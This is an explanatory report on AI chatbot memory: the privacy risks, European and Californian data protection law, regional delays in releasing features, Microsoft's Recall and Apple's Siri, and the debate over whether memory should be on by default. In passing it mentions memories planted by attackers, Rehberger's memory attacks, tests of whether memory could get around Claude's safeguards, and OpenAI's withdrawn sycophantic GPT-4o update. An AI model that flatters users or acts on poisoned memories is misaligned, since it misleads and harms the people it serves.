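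Deleting a chat may not be enough for someone who needs to hide it, such as a person planning to leave an abusive partner, because the assistant may still have the details in memory. A separate account with its own password is much safer than any memory setting. If that isn't possible, the person can use a temporary chat, which stays out of both the history and the memory, although the browser may still record the visit.

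Since September 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their account to a teenager's and turn off memory in the teenager's account. Linking doesn't normally let parents read the teenager's conversations, though OpenAI may alert them if it detects signs of serious danger. A family that shares one account on a tablet doesn't have this separation between parent and teenager.

Employers have the clearest access. Microsoft applies the same retention rules and investigation procedures to Copilot's memories as to work email, chats and documents. An organisation can find and remove AI-related data with the tools it already uses in legal disputes, and an administrator can control personalisation for everyone. If an employee mentions a health problem while asking Copilot to help rearrange a deadline, someone at work may be able to find it, as they could in an email.

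These powers also protect employees from attackers. Copilot records each change to memory in the organisation's audit log, so that security staff can look for suspicious ones. Microsoft wants staff eventually to be able to trace how a particular memory influenced a later answer, which they would need to do to find a memory planted by an attacker. But the more completely an employer can trace a memory, the more it can learn about the employee. Microsoft doesn't explain how far it would limit staff who come across something personal while looking for an attack.

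Employers would have much of this access even without memory, because they can often search or export the chat logs too. Memory mainly gathers remarks from many conversations into one place and makes a personal one more likely to come up in a reply at work. Using a private account on a private device for anything personal is safer than turning memory off at work.

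## What does data protection law require of automatic memory?

In Europe, a company needs a legal reason to keep any note about a user, and for a note about health it nearly always needs the user's explicit consent. California doesn't make companies ask first, but it gives people rights over what a chatbot has stored or guessed about them. European rules probably delayed some memory features in Europe, although companies have said little about the reasons for the delays.

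### One guess about a user's health

Europe's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies throughout the European Economic Area. The UK has kept a nearly identical version. Both cover any information that relates to an identifiable person, whether the person supplied it or a system inferred it.

Suppose the woman with coeliac disease had never named her condition. She asks for gluten-free lunches, then whether oats are safe, and the chatbot writes the note "The user has coeliac disease." The company needs a legal basis for keeping that note, most likely consent or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest lets a company use data without asking if it passes a three-step test. According to the Spanish regulator's guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026), the company must identify its purpose clearly,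 show that it needs the data for that purpose, and check that the person's interests and rights don't outweigh it. A company could make a reasonable case for remembering that someone likes short answers.

Using a diagnosis is harder to justify, because health data is special category data. The GDPR forbids companies to use such data unless they have both a legal basis and one of a short list of exceptions. Legitimate interest isn't on the list, so the realistic exception for a consumer chatbot is explicit consent. The company needs an exception even if the woman raised the subject herself. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK version of the GDPR, told an organisation asking about ChatGPT that the extra condition applies "whether the data is requested or provided without prompting". According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the ICO has also warned that AI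 agents may infer sensitive details unexpectedly, and that companies still need a valid exception when this happens.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information revealing a sensitive fact indirectly gets the same protection as information that states it directly. A note such as "packs gluten-free lunches" might therefore count as health data, although plenty of people avoid gluten without being ill. Many people in the study by Dash and colleagues had sensitive details in ChatGPT's memory, so companies can't treat this as a rare problem.

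The company must also decide why it is collecting the note, and must not reuse it in ways that are incompatible with that purpose. The woman wanted ideas for lunch, but a purpose such as "personalising your experience" would also cover the restaurant and the cover letter, so it would limit almost nothing. In a January 2026 report on AI agents, the ICO listed overly broad purposes among the new risks. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, advises that companies still need a specific purpose when the product is open-ended. The AEPD's remedy is to divide memory by purpose, so that information a user gave for one task isn't available in another.

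Data minimisation means keeping only the data needed for the purpose. For an assistant, that would probably mean storing a user's need for gluten-free food without the diagnosis. The same rule applies to connected apps. In an example from the AEPD, an agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. Reading years of email to find one hotel booking is closer to downloading the whole list.

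The note may also be wrong, since she might have been cooking for her partner. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and up to date, and gives people the right to have errors corrected. Loomba and Leong treat a system's false conclusion about a gluten allergy as an accuracy problem under this rule. The AEPD adds that memory should contain no contradictions, especially if the system will use it to draw conclusions about people.

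She can ask for a copy of her data, and the company normally has a month to provide it. The copy should include the guess as well as what she typed. A link to the memory page probably wouldn't be enough, because those pages can be incomplete. The AEPD points out that system logs also store personal data, so companies need to design them with these requests in mind.

### Erasing what the system worked out

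The right to erasure requires a company to delete personal data "without undue delay" in certain cases, including when someone withdraws the consent the company relied on. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) argues that a message is easy to find, but what the system inferred from it is difficult to delete. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) points out that paraphrases in other messages can also survive.

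*Forget the Lineage* proposes a system that encrypts each memory and records which messages went into it. When the user asks to forget a message, the system destroys the keys to that message and to everything derived from it. Copies in old backups then become unreadable, even if the company can't edit the backups. But this also destroys useful memories. If users ask to forget a share p of their messages, a memory based on f messages survives with a probability of about

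(1 − p)^f

With p at 1%, a memory based on four messages would survive about 96% of the time, and a summary based on 300 messages about 5% of the time. The paper therefore advises developers to write each memory from only a few messages. This advice is hard to apply to chat-history memory, which works by summarising as much as possible. The paper also describes a looser rule that keeps more memories, but warns companies that use it not to claim that they have erased the derived data.

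No mainstream product is known to work this way. If a company can't trace which notes came from a message, it can still meet an erasure request by deleting the user's entire memory, but a user who wants only one fact deleted then loses everything else.

The AEPD also recommends setting expiry dates for stored data and letting users switch memory off where the task allows it. It distinguishes switching memory off from telling the system to ignore what it has stored. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" does the latter, so it probably wouldn't satisfy an erasure request.

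### Does continuing to chat count as consent?

Continuing to chat almost certainly doesn't count as consent under the GDPR, which requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and shown by a clear affirmative action. According to the ICO's advice on ChatGPT, an organisation can't obtain consent by updating its privacy policy. Someone who asks for lunch ideas after a policy change hasn't shown whether she wants the company to store her diagnosis.

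A notice that memory is on, with a switch somewhere in the settings, isn't consent, because consent requires an action and leaving a switch alone isn't one. If the company relies on legitimate interest instead, it has to tell people what it is doing and let them object, and a clear notice can help with both. So European law doesn't obviously forbid a memory that is on by default and keeps only harmless preferences. But users also tell the same system about their illnesses, and it has to separate that information from the harmless preferences reliably.

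An instruction such as "remember that I'm coeliac" is much better evidence of consent. The user is deliberately asking the chatbot to store one specific detail, which probably comes close to explicit consent if she knows roughly what the company will do with it. But ChatGPT users rarely make such requests.

Users may also not know what they are agreeing to. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, compared 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies. The policies were about 54% longer than those of traditional software, required college-level reading ability and were often vague. A company that explains memory only in such a document would struggle to show that its users were informed.

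People must also be able to withdraw consent, and the ICO tells companies that rely on it for personalised content to be ready for this. The AEPD suggests letting people choose by type of data, type of use and recipient. Of the three largest assistants, Claude comes closest to this for health, because users have to opt in. OpenAI warns that memory may include sensitive details, which puts much of the burden on the user and may not be enough. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* reports that a taskforce of European regulators that examined ChatGPT concluded that a company can't pass its legal risks to users through terms that make them responsible for what they type.

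Even full consent from the user doesn't cover health data about other people. The note about Anna's cancer in the earlier example is her health data, and nobody else can consent for her. The GDPR doesn't apply to private people who discuss a friend's illness at home, but it does apply to the company that stores the note. It is hard to find an exception that clearly covers such notes, so this may be the weakest part of memory's legal position.

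### How settled is this?

Much of this section applies general rules, because regulators have published little about memory in the chatbots people use at home. The AEPD's guidance discusses memory in detail but addresses organisations and doesn't cover domestic use. A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* notes that the ICO's January report isn't formal guidance, and according to LegalVision the ICO is also reviewing its main AI guidance after a 2025 change in UK law. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, published draft guidelines on collecting web pages to train AI. These concern training, but their advice to date the data and check it before use would be sensible for stored notes too (EDPB, 2026).

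The law may change. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, would let AI providers rely on legitimate interest for developing and operating AI if they add safeguards and an unconditional right to opt out. According to *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of conference slides from 2026, it would also let them process "residual" special category data under certain conditions. The European Parliament was still considering the package in July. If it passes in this form, companies would have a stronger case for turning memory on by default for ordinary details. The rules on health data might change much less, because a diagnosis that a product deliberately saves for later use is hard to describe as residual.

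### California, children and health organisations

The California Consumer Privacy Act treats an inference as personal information if a company uses it to build a profile of someone. Loomba and Leong conclude that the law can regulate what a system infers about a user as much as what the user told it. The woman could therefore ask to see the guess about coeliac disease and have it corrected. Her right to have it deleted is less certain, because that right covers information a business collected from the consumer, and a company could argue that it produced the guess itself.

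The larger difference is that, for most adults, California law lets a company store the note first and leaves the person to find it and act. Users can limit some uses of sensitive information and stop a company from selling their data, but they have to know the note exists. Memory that is on by default fits California law much more easily than it fits the GDPR.

European and US law both give children extra protection. If a company relies on consent for an online service, the GDPR requires a parent's permission for anyone under 16, and countries may lower that age to 13. A 14-year-old could therefore agree to chatbot memory in the UK but not in Germany. US federal law requires a parent's permission before an online service collects data from a child under 13, and California forbids businesses to sell the data of anyone under 16 without an opt-in. Google limits connected apps to adults, which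 avoids most of these questions for that feature. OpenAI lets parents turn memory off for a teenager, but according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, the teenager must first accept an invitation to link the accounts. Teenagers who decline, or whose parents never ask, therefore keep control of the memory setting.

How US law protects health information depends mainly on who holds it. HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. A hospital that lets staff put patient details into a chatbot needs a contract with the chatbot's maker, and using a memory feature outside that contract could break the law. This explains why Anthropic and OpenAI are more cautious with memory for health organisations. But HIPAA generally doesn't cover the copy of a record that a patient puts in a consumer app. In September 2026, OpenAI began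 letting ChatGPT users ask for explanations of records and measurements in a Health tab. HIPAA may therefore protect a blood test result in a hospital's files but not in the patient's own ChatGPT account. Under the GDPR, the result is special category data in both places.

### Features that came late to Europe

OpenAI released ChatGPT's chat-history memory on 10 April 2025, but not in some European countries. DailyAI's *ChatGPT now remembers everything you've ever told it* (2025) quotes an announcement in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, listed these countries without giving a reason. OpenAI said elsewhere that they required further external reviews to meet local rules.

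The feature reached European subscribers four weeks later, but it was off until the user turned it on. Elsewhere, paying users who already had memory enabled received the upgrade automatically. When OpenAI extended the feature to free accounts in June, Europeans saw a prompt asking whether to enable it, while other users again got it without being asked. The release notes don't explain the difference, but it is what one would expect if OpenAI thought it needed consent in Europe.

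| Feature | Release outside Europe | Europe | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT chat-history memory, paid plans | 10 April 2025 | 8 May 2025, off by default | External reviews to meet local rules |
| ChatGPT chat-history memory, free accounts | 3 June 2025 | Same date, after a prompt | No delay |
| ChatGPT's "dots", agents that keep working between conversations | 29 September 2026, Pro plan | 2 December 2026, Pro plan | None in the release notes |
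| Gemini's Personal Intelligence | January 2026, starting in the US | Not available in late November 2026 | None |
| Gemini Spark, an agent that acts through the user's logged-in accounts | More than 160 countries by July 2026 | Not available in September 2026 | None |

The December date for dots comes from Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes OpenAI's announcements.

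OpenAI also treated personal and business customers differently. In May 2025 it gave organisations on its Team plan worldwide access to connectors that let ChatGPT search their Dropbox or SharePoint files, but withheld several of these from personal subscribers in Europe. One likely reason is that a business customer takes on much of the legal responsibility for its files and can instruct OpenAI how to handle them, whereas OpenAI has to find the legal basis itself for handling an individual's files.

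Data protection law doesn't explain every gap in where these features are available. Google withholds both Personal Intelligence and Spark from Nigeria as well as Europe, and the GDPR can't explain Nigeria's exclusion. *Google adds three features to its AI plans, and keeps a fourth* (Constantin, 2026) compares Google with Apple, which has withheld its new version of Siri from the EU and blames competition-law demands that rival assistants get the same access to its system. Google may have similar worries, since Constantin reports that it will soon have to let rival assistants on Android phones match what Spark can do. Some gaps may have nothing to do with the law. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a yearly review that works only with memory on, was available in the UK but in no EU country. The six countries where it was offered all use English widely, so language is at least as good an explanation.

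### What GovAI counted

The most systematic evidence on delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU.

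That makes 68 cases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately. Using public sources, the researchers tentatively judged that regulation was the main cause in 56 of them. Nine had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the most important regulatory barrier, especially for companies that wanted to train models on personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, though its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the period.

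The study counts models, so it provides little evidence about memory. A model released in Boston and Paris on the same day counts as on time even if the company leaves memory out in Paris. GovAI found no public model that a company had delayed or withheld in Europe in the first five months of 2026, but during those months Google was extending Personal Intelligence to Americans, and Europeans were still waiting for it in November. The legal problems also differ. Training raises the question of whether a company may use people's data to build a model at all, while a memory feature requires the company to justify each stored note and be able to correct and erase it.

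Companies withheld more in the EU than in the UK, although their laws are very similar. GovAI attributes this to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to regulators there taking longer to explain how the rules apply to language models. If that is right, clearer guidance could shorten some delays without weakening anyone's rights.

### Lost tools or better ones?

John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, argues that policymakers should count delays as a harm when they write and apply AI rules. Markeviciute reports this view in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* and presents the GDPR as slowing AI in Europe. Delays to memory features probably hurt people with lasting needs most. A blind woman in Lyon who wants Gemini to find a booking in her inbox has to find it herself, though she might gladly have agreed to whatever Google asked. Europeans also pay the same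 price as users elsewhere for subscriptions with fewer features.

The opposing view is that the law makes companies build something better. ChatGPT's memory partly supports this. Europeans waited four weeks for it but were then given a choice that other users weren't. Being asked matters a great deal because most people leave settings alone. In *So OpenAI’s solution to the EU’s privacy laws is*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an angry European subscriber objected to paying full price without the feature, but wanted it to come with meaningful consent and real deletion. Many Europeans might reasonably want the same.

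The improvement was modest, though. OpenAI only added a question at the start, and nothing in its release notes suggests that Europeans also got more reliable deletion or a memory that keeps information about work and health separate. These features are more expensive to build than a question, and companies probably won't build them until regulators enforce the existing rules on purpose limitation and erasure.

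Google's Personal Intelligence is the harder case for both sides. It is already opt-in, so the lack of a consent screen can't be the only thing keeping it out of Europe. One possible obstacle is that inboxes contain details about the health, religion and family troubles of other people, who haven't consented. If that is the reason, the law is protecting people other than the user, and Google would have to filter what Gemini reads before launching in Europe. If the reason is competition law or Google's own priorities, Europeans are going without the feature and gaining no privacy protection. Google hasn't said which it is.

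## Why did companies hold back, and why did they then go ahead?

Companies also moved slowly in the United States, where they were mostly free to turn memory on without asking users, so European law can't fully explain the delays. Microsoft pulled a memory feature five days before its release date, and Apple took more than two years to deliver a Siri that could use personal information. The companies have mostly attributed the delays to security, quality and cost, and very little is public about their internal discussions. They have said even less about why they went ahead. Competition was probably a large part of the reason, because users find it harder to leave an assistant that already has information about them.

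### From a small test to a default

On 13 February 2024, OpenAI began testing memory with a small portion of ChatGPT's users. Metz (2024), in *ChatGPT is going to start remembering personal details about you now*, reported that the test included hundreds of thousands of people and that OpenAI planned to review their feedback before going further. The memory held a couple of thousand tokens, or about 1,500 words, and OpenAI had designed it not to store passwords or passport numbers. The general release began in April 2024 and reached free users in September. By then OpenAI had added a notice that appears when ChatGPT saves something, a change it credited to feedback from the test.

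In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations. People who had already opted out of memory stayed out. On 3 June 2025, free users got a version that covered only their recent conversations. On 4 June 2026, OpenAI released a rebuilt memory system, which keeps one summary continually up to date, again to subscribers first.

Anthropic started with the opposite approach. In August 2025, it gave some paying users a Claude that searched old conversations only on request. Willison praised this design on 12 September, but had to add a correction because Anthropic had given work teams an additional memory feature the day before, which he thought looked much more like OpenAI's. Users had to turn it on, and administrators could block it for a whole organisation. VentureBeat described the opt-in as one of the things that set Claude apart from ChatGPT and Gemini. Pro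 and Max subscribers got the feature next, and it was optional for them too, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces memory feature for Claude Pro and Max*. By November 2026, memory was on by default for every individual plan, including the free one, so this difference from its rivals had lasted little more than a year.

Google turned on Gemini's memory of past chats by default, but it left another memory feature, Personal Intelligence, off when it launched it for US subscribers in January 2026. Fortune reported that Google did this to give people more control over privacy and security. Google had also trained Gemini to avoid making assumptions about sensitive matters such as health unless the user raised them. By late November, Personal Intelligence was rolling out across most of the world outside Europe, and users still had to opt in.

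### Recall

The most damaging episode for any company involved Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced on 20 May 2024. Recall takes a picture of the user's screen every so often so that the user can later search for anything they have seen. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) explains that the pictures stay on the computer, and that Microsoft neither receives them nor trains AI on them. In that respect Recall was more private than a chatbot's memory, which is usually stored on the company's servers.

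Keeping Recall's pictures on the computer didn't help much, because critics were mainly worried about people who could get into the computer. Two days after the announcement, a critic quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Makes Security, Privacy Changes To Recall Feature For Copilot+ PCs* warned that hackers could use Recall to rob executives, governments could use it to find journalists' sources, and someone sharing the device could impersonate its owner. Security researcher Alexander Hagenah then wrote a tool that extracted Recall's data. He said it took only "very basic SQLite parsing", meaning that the tool read an ordinary database file, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Flips Off AI Recall After Alarming Privacy Backlash Concerns*.

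In early June, Microsoft made three changes. Recall would stay off unless the user chose it during setup. Users would have to enrol in Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN, and prove they were present before searching. The computer would decrypt the pictures only after that check. Microsoft also said it had encrypted the search index, which suggests the index had not been encrypted before. On 13 June, five days before the planned release, Microsoft restricted Recall to volunteer testers.

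Microsoft released Recall on 25 April 2025 (*Responsible AI and trustworthy innovation on Windows*, 2025), ten months after the date originally planned. ITPro's *Third time lucky?* confirms that users had to opt in. In January 2026, Windows Central's *You won* reported that, according to people familiar with Microsoft's plans, the company believed Recall had failed in its current form and was looking for ways to develop the idea further. The article doesn't say whether few people turned Recall on or whether those who did were disappointed.

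A possible replacement for Recall appeared in October 2026. *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) describes a test app that stores only what the user chooses to save, such as a web page, a file or a screenshot, and lets AI search the collection. The drawback is that people have to remember to save things. Microsoft hasn't announced the app or connected it to Recall. *Windows 11* (2026), a German news article from November, reports that Microsoft plans to extend Recall itself to more people after some changes, so the company may well offer both.

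### Siri

Apple, by contrast, drew complaints because its feature was missing. In June 2024, it showed a Siri that would use the owner's messages, emails and photos, and built much of its iPhone 16 marketing around this. In March 2025, it postponed the new Siri indefinitely and replaced the executive in charge, John Giannandrea, with Mike Rockwell, according to AppleInsider. The Keyword, a small outlet, reports that Apple settled a lawsuit by iPhone 16 buyers over the missing features for $250 million in December 2025.

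Rockwell gave an unusually direct explanation of the delay in June 2026, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*. Apple had a first version working in 2025, built on top of the old Siri, but decided that it didn't deliver the experience the company wanted and rebuilt the whole system. His account is believable because Fortune (2026) also describes Apple's first AI launch as a misstep, with several delays and promises about features that weren't ready. It may be incomplete, though, since an executive presenting a new product has an incentive to attribute a delay to high standards. Rockwell didn't give privacy as a reason for dropping the earlier version.

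The new Siri came out with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026. Apple (2026) says Siri can find a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Apple also says that when a request needs its servers, it doesn't store the personal data or make it available to anyone, including itself. At launch, Siri's new features were missing from iPhones and iPads in the EU and from all devices in China.

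### Private chats in public

Two episodes in 2025 showed how easily people can agree to something they don't understand, though neither involved memory. Meta's AI app had a public feed called Discover, where users could post their conversations. In June, journalists found people there asking about medical conditions and legal trouble, often with their names attached and apparently without realising that strangers could read their posts. Users had to tap a share button to post a conversation. Meta later added a warning.

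ChatGPT users could create a link to a conversation and tick a box that let search engines find it. At the end of July, Fast Company reported that Google was listing thousands of these conversations, some of them very personal. OpenAI removed the option almost immediately and began working with search engines to take the pages down.

In both cases the company could accurately say that users had opted in, but many of them probably wanted to send a chat to one friend and misread what the button did. This suggests that an opt-in, including one for memory, protects people only if they can tell what they are opting in to. The two cases also gave companies a new reason to worry about memory, since a memory summary contains much the same material as those chats.

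### Complaints that ChatGPT knew too much

When ChatGPT began using all past chats in April 2025, some people who knew the technology well had doubts. VentureBeat quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, saying that many people would love the feature but he wouldn't turn it on. He didn't want a chatbot he used for work to mention personal details or quietly change its answers because of old conversations. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, worried that ChatGPT would think less of him for a beginner's programming question he had asked seven months earlier.

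OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update that month but kept memory and its default setting, and it extended the feature to free users within two months. By September it had added separate memory for projects, which partly answers Mollick's complaint, though only for people who set up a project. Axios was still warning in May 2026 that small changes to a chatbot's memory could trigger a backlash. So far, complaints about chat memory have mostly led to new settings, whereas complaints about Recall changed its default before release.

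### What made them cautious

The table separates what companies have said publicly from what outsiders have to infer. The inferences are plausible, but no company document supports any of them.

| Reason to wait | What companies have said | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Microsoft said people have to trust Recall to get its full value | That rivals chose opt-in for similar features to avoid a Recall of their own |
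| Law | OpenAI said European rules required external reviews; Apple cited regulatory requirements in China | That data protection law keeps Google's Personal Intelligence out of Europe |
| Security | Microsoft gave security as a reason for holding Recall back | That the risk of memory poisoning delayed any chatbot's memory |
| Quality | Apple dropped a working Siri; OpenAI said free users had to wait for a version that met its standard | That companies had measured how often memory made answers worse |
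| Cost | OpenAI said its newer memory had been too expensive to offer to free users | That smaller memories on free accounts also help to sell subscriptions |

Cost is the least discussed of these reasons but one of the best documented. In its June 2026 announcement, OpenAI said the new system became "practical to serve at scale" only after the company cut the computing power needed to offer it to free users by about a factor of five. The background process has to run for hundreds of millions of accounts, and the notes make each reply more expensive because the model processes them along with the question.

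ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in February 2024. If each had sent ten messages a week, and a full memory of 2,000 tokens had gone with every message, the model would have had to process about 2 trillion extra tokens a week. Companies can reuse some of this work within a conversation, but they can't reuse it between users, as they can with the standard instructions shared by all chats, because every user's notes are different.

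Quality and cost also limited what memory could do at first. OpenAI says the 2025 version of its background process was never good enough to work alone, so it ran alongside the older list of notes. Anthropic says that before giving memory to Pro and Max subscribers, it tested whether remembering could reinforce harmful patterns of conversation or get around Claude's safeguards, and made some adjustments. The Decoder's report doesn't say what Anthropic found.

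Security is a less convincing explanation for why chatbot companies held back. OpenAI gave memory to free users in September 2024, the same month it blocked one of the attacks Rehberger had demonstrated. Either OpenAI thought the fix was enough or it didn't think the problem was serious enough to justify waiting. Microsoft was in a much weaker position with Recall, because its critics had a working tool before the product was on sale.

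### Why they went ahead

Companies went ahead partly because memory is useful and had improved. People dislike repeating themselves, and OpenAI's own tests showed large gains in recall between 2024 and 2026. But usefulness alone would only justify offering memory, which a company could do while leaving it off by default.

Companies have commercial reasons to have memory on. Metz pointed out at the time of the first test that a detailed history of each user helps internet companies to keep their customers. Allie K. Miller, an AI investor quoted by VentureBeat, said in 2025 that "memory is the moat," arguing that as models become interchangeable, people will choose between assistants by how well each one knows them. Google's rivals have a further reason to hurry, because Google already holds years of its users' emails, photos and searches.

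Economists call what keeps such customers in place a switching cost. Suppose someone gets a value of q from her current assistant without memory, and would get r from a rival. Her current assistant's memory adds m, and she can take a share s of that value with her. She is better off staying as long as

r − q < (1 − s)m

If a user can't take any of her chatbot's memory with her, a rival has to be better by the memory's full value before she should switch. That value grows with use, so being early matters. It stays at zero for anyone who never turns memory on, so the default matters too. If people change the memory setting as rarely as Malki's respondents changed the training setting, an opt-in feature would make switching harder for very few customers.

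Export and import tools raise s. When Anthropic gave Claude's memory to work teams in September 2025, it let them download each project's memory and take it to ChatGPT or Gemini. They could also import memories into Claude, but Anthropic called this experimental and warned that Claude might not keep personal details unrelated to work. Anthropic had far fewer consumer users than OpenAI, so it had more to gain from making it easy to switch. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports that the data ChatGPT users can download no longer includes their memories. If so, ChatGPT may have moved the other way.

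People can also ask an assistant to list everything it has stored about them and paste the answer into a rival. The list may be missing a lot: when Jarin and colleagues asked ChatGPT for its stored details, it gave well under half of them. If the coeliac woman's diagnosis is lost in the move, her new assistant may suggest an ordinary restaurant while she assumes it has that information.

But there is a good argument that memory does less to keep users from switching than Miller thinks. Sumida and colleagues found that a short summary satisfied people about as well as a fuller memory. If a summary provides most of the value, then m is mostly a page of notes that a user could retype in ten minutes. Connected apps would make switching harder than notes do, particularly if one company runs both the assistant and the inbox.

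A memory that isn't tied to one assistant would reduce the problem further. Microsoft's Pantheon test includes a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting AI tools to outside data, so that assistants such as Claude could read what the user has saved. The user could then switch assistants without moving the collection.

Advertising gives companies another reason to want personal context, but the evidence that it drove these decisions is weak. OpenAI began testing ads almost two years after it launched memory, so ads may have been a later opportunity. Google had an advertising business all along, and its October 2026 policy change shows that it sees some use for connected data in advertising. Neither company has given advertising as a reason for making memory a default.

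### Did the defaults change for good?

Caution delayed automatic chat memory but did not prevent it. Claude went from recall on request to automatic memory, and ChatGPT kept its default despite the early complaints and the sycophancy episode. Features that read a person's screen, inbox or files have so far remained opt-in.

| Feature | Original default | Default in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's use of past chats | On for subscribers outside Europe with memory enabled (April 2025) | On |
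| Claude's automatic memory | Off (September 2025) | On for individual plans |
| Windows Recall | On, in the plan announced in May 2024 | Off |
| Gemini's Personal Intelligence | Off (January 2026) | Off |
| ChatGPT's record of activity on a Mac | Off, in an earlier test called Chronicle | Off |

The last row is the best sign that Recall had a lasting effect beyond Microsoft. In 2026, OpenAI released Chronicle, a test feature that built memories from what was on a developer's screen. Users had to opt in to Chronicle, but Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex* immediately compared it to Recall. In August, OpenAI replaced it with Computer History, which doesn't use screenshots. 9to5Mac reports that it records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps instead. It is off by default, and users can choose which apps and websites to include.

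OpenAI hasn't said that Recall influenced any of this, and Apple's permission rules are a simpler explanation for part of it. On a Mac, an outside developer's app can't watch the screen or read activity in other apps until the user grants permission, so OpenAI could not have turned the feature on silently. Microsoft had no such barrier because it makes Windows. The permission rules don't explain as well why OpenAI dropped the screenshots, although a record of someone's typing can be just as revealing as a picture of it.

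Opt-in also gives people less control than it seems to, because use is automatic after that one choice. Anyone who wants Computer History must also have ChatGPT's memory on. And only the account holder gets a choice. In August 2026, ChatGPT became able to search a Mac user's Apple Messages with the user's permission. Sataua (2026) reported in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that security experts were most worried about the people on the other end of those conversations, who had never opted in.

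## Should memory be on by default, and with what limits?

People who argue about chatbot memory mostly agree that users should be able to see, correct and delete what a chatbot keeps. They disagree about the default. Some want memory on unless the user refuses it, and others want the user to make a clear choice first. Some want the chatbot to look back only when the user asks, and others want memory on but divided between areas of life. The default matters a great deal because few people change it, but that doesn't show which default is right. Researchers have tested very few of the possible limits with users.

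### Four positions

The companies behind the largest assistants have mostly turned memory on by default, with a way to opt out, and they defend this by saying that memory is useful. When OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, looked forward to "AI systems that get to know you over your life" (quoted in Ireri, 2025, *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*). That is a reason to offer memory, but not to turn it on by default. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, comes closer to a policy case. Its *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026) argues that governments should focus on keeping personalisation transparent, competitive and under users' control, rather than on whether it should exist. ITIF wants users to be able to manage or delete memories and opt out when appropriate, which assumes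 that memory is already on. It worries that stricter rules would hold back technology that many people value and expect.

Some people think companies should have to ask before turning memory on. In an interview published by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, a privacy researcher says the industry convinced the US Federal Trade Commission about two decades ago that an opt-in rule for internet tracking would prevent a commercial internet from developing. The researcher thinks companies no longer need that excuse and should collect nothing until a person makes an affirmative choice. But the examples of such a choice include creating an account, which most ChatGPT users have done.

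European law requires more than that, and some users want more too. The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to give explicit consent each time the system creates a memory. "Opt-in" can therefore mean consenting once to all memories or separately to each one.

Willison is the best-known critic of automatic use. He wants to decide what the model reads, because that determines what it writes. In one experiment, he asked ChatGPT to guess where a photo had been taken, then realised it could tell which town he was in from his earlier chats, and had to start again. Many people open a new chat to get a second opinion, which is less useful if the first conversation has influenced it. Willison prefers the design Claude had in September 2025, when it searched old chats only on request.

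Willison would accept automatic memory inside a project. He imagines a woodworking project where the chatbot plays an expert pangolin and his other chats are unaffected. This puts him partly in the fourth camp. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, makes the fullest case for that camp's position. Joshi (2025) suggests in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* that users should be able to tell an assistant to use their health conversations only when they ask for health advice, and "never for work-related tasks".

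*Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, by CDT's chief technologist Miranda Bogen, describes someone who uses one tool to draft work emails, interpret blood tests and plan a budget. Nothing obvious stops the tool from drawing on all of it when the person asks which careers might suit them. Bogen expects companies to resist keeping this information separate, because a fuller picture of each user helps them keep customers and influence what they buy. In Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026), she adds that the more information a system has about someone, the more naturally it can ask for further private details.

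Bogen mainly criticises. Her essay doesn't say whether memory should start on or off, and she doubts that voluntary measures will be enough. In *How Advanced AI Systems Are Personalized*, Sampson and Bogen (2025) also note that people differ in how far they have asked for personalisation and how aware of it they are, so a single switch can't show what they have agreed to. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) goes further than CDT by proposing a personal memory that the user governs and can move between services. Each service would see only what fits its role, the user's consent and the purpose. The lab acknowledges that earlier personal data stores had trouble attracting users.

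### How much the default decides

In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. About 48% ended up on the list when they had to tick a box to be contacted, compared with about 96% when they had to tick a box to avoid it. The wording changed along with the default, so the default may not explain the whole gap. Defaults also matter outside privacy. *When and why defaults influence decisions*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, pooled 58 studies and found an average effect of about 0.68 standard deviations, with a lot of variation between studies.

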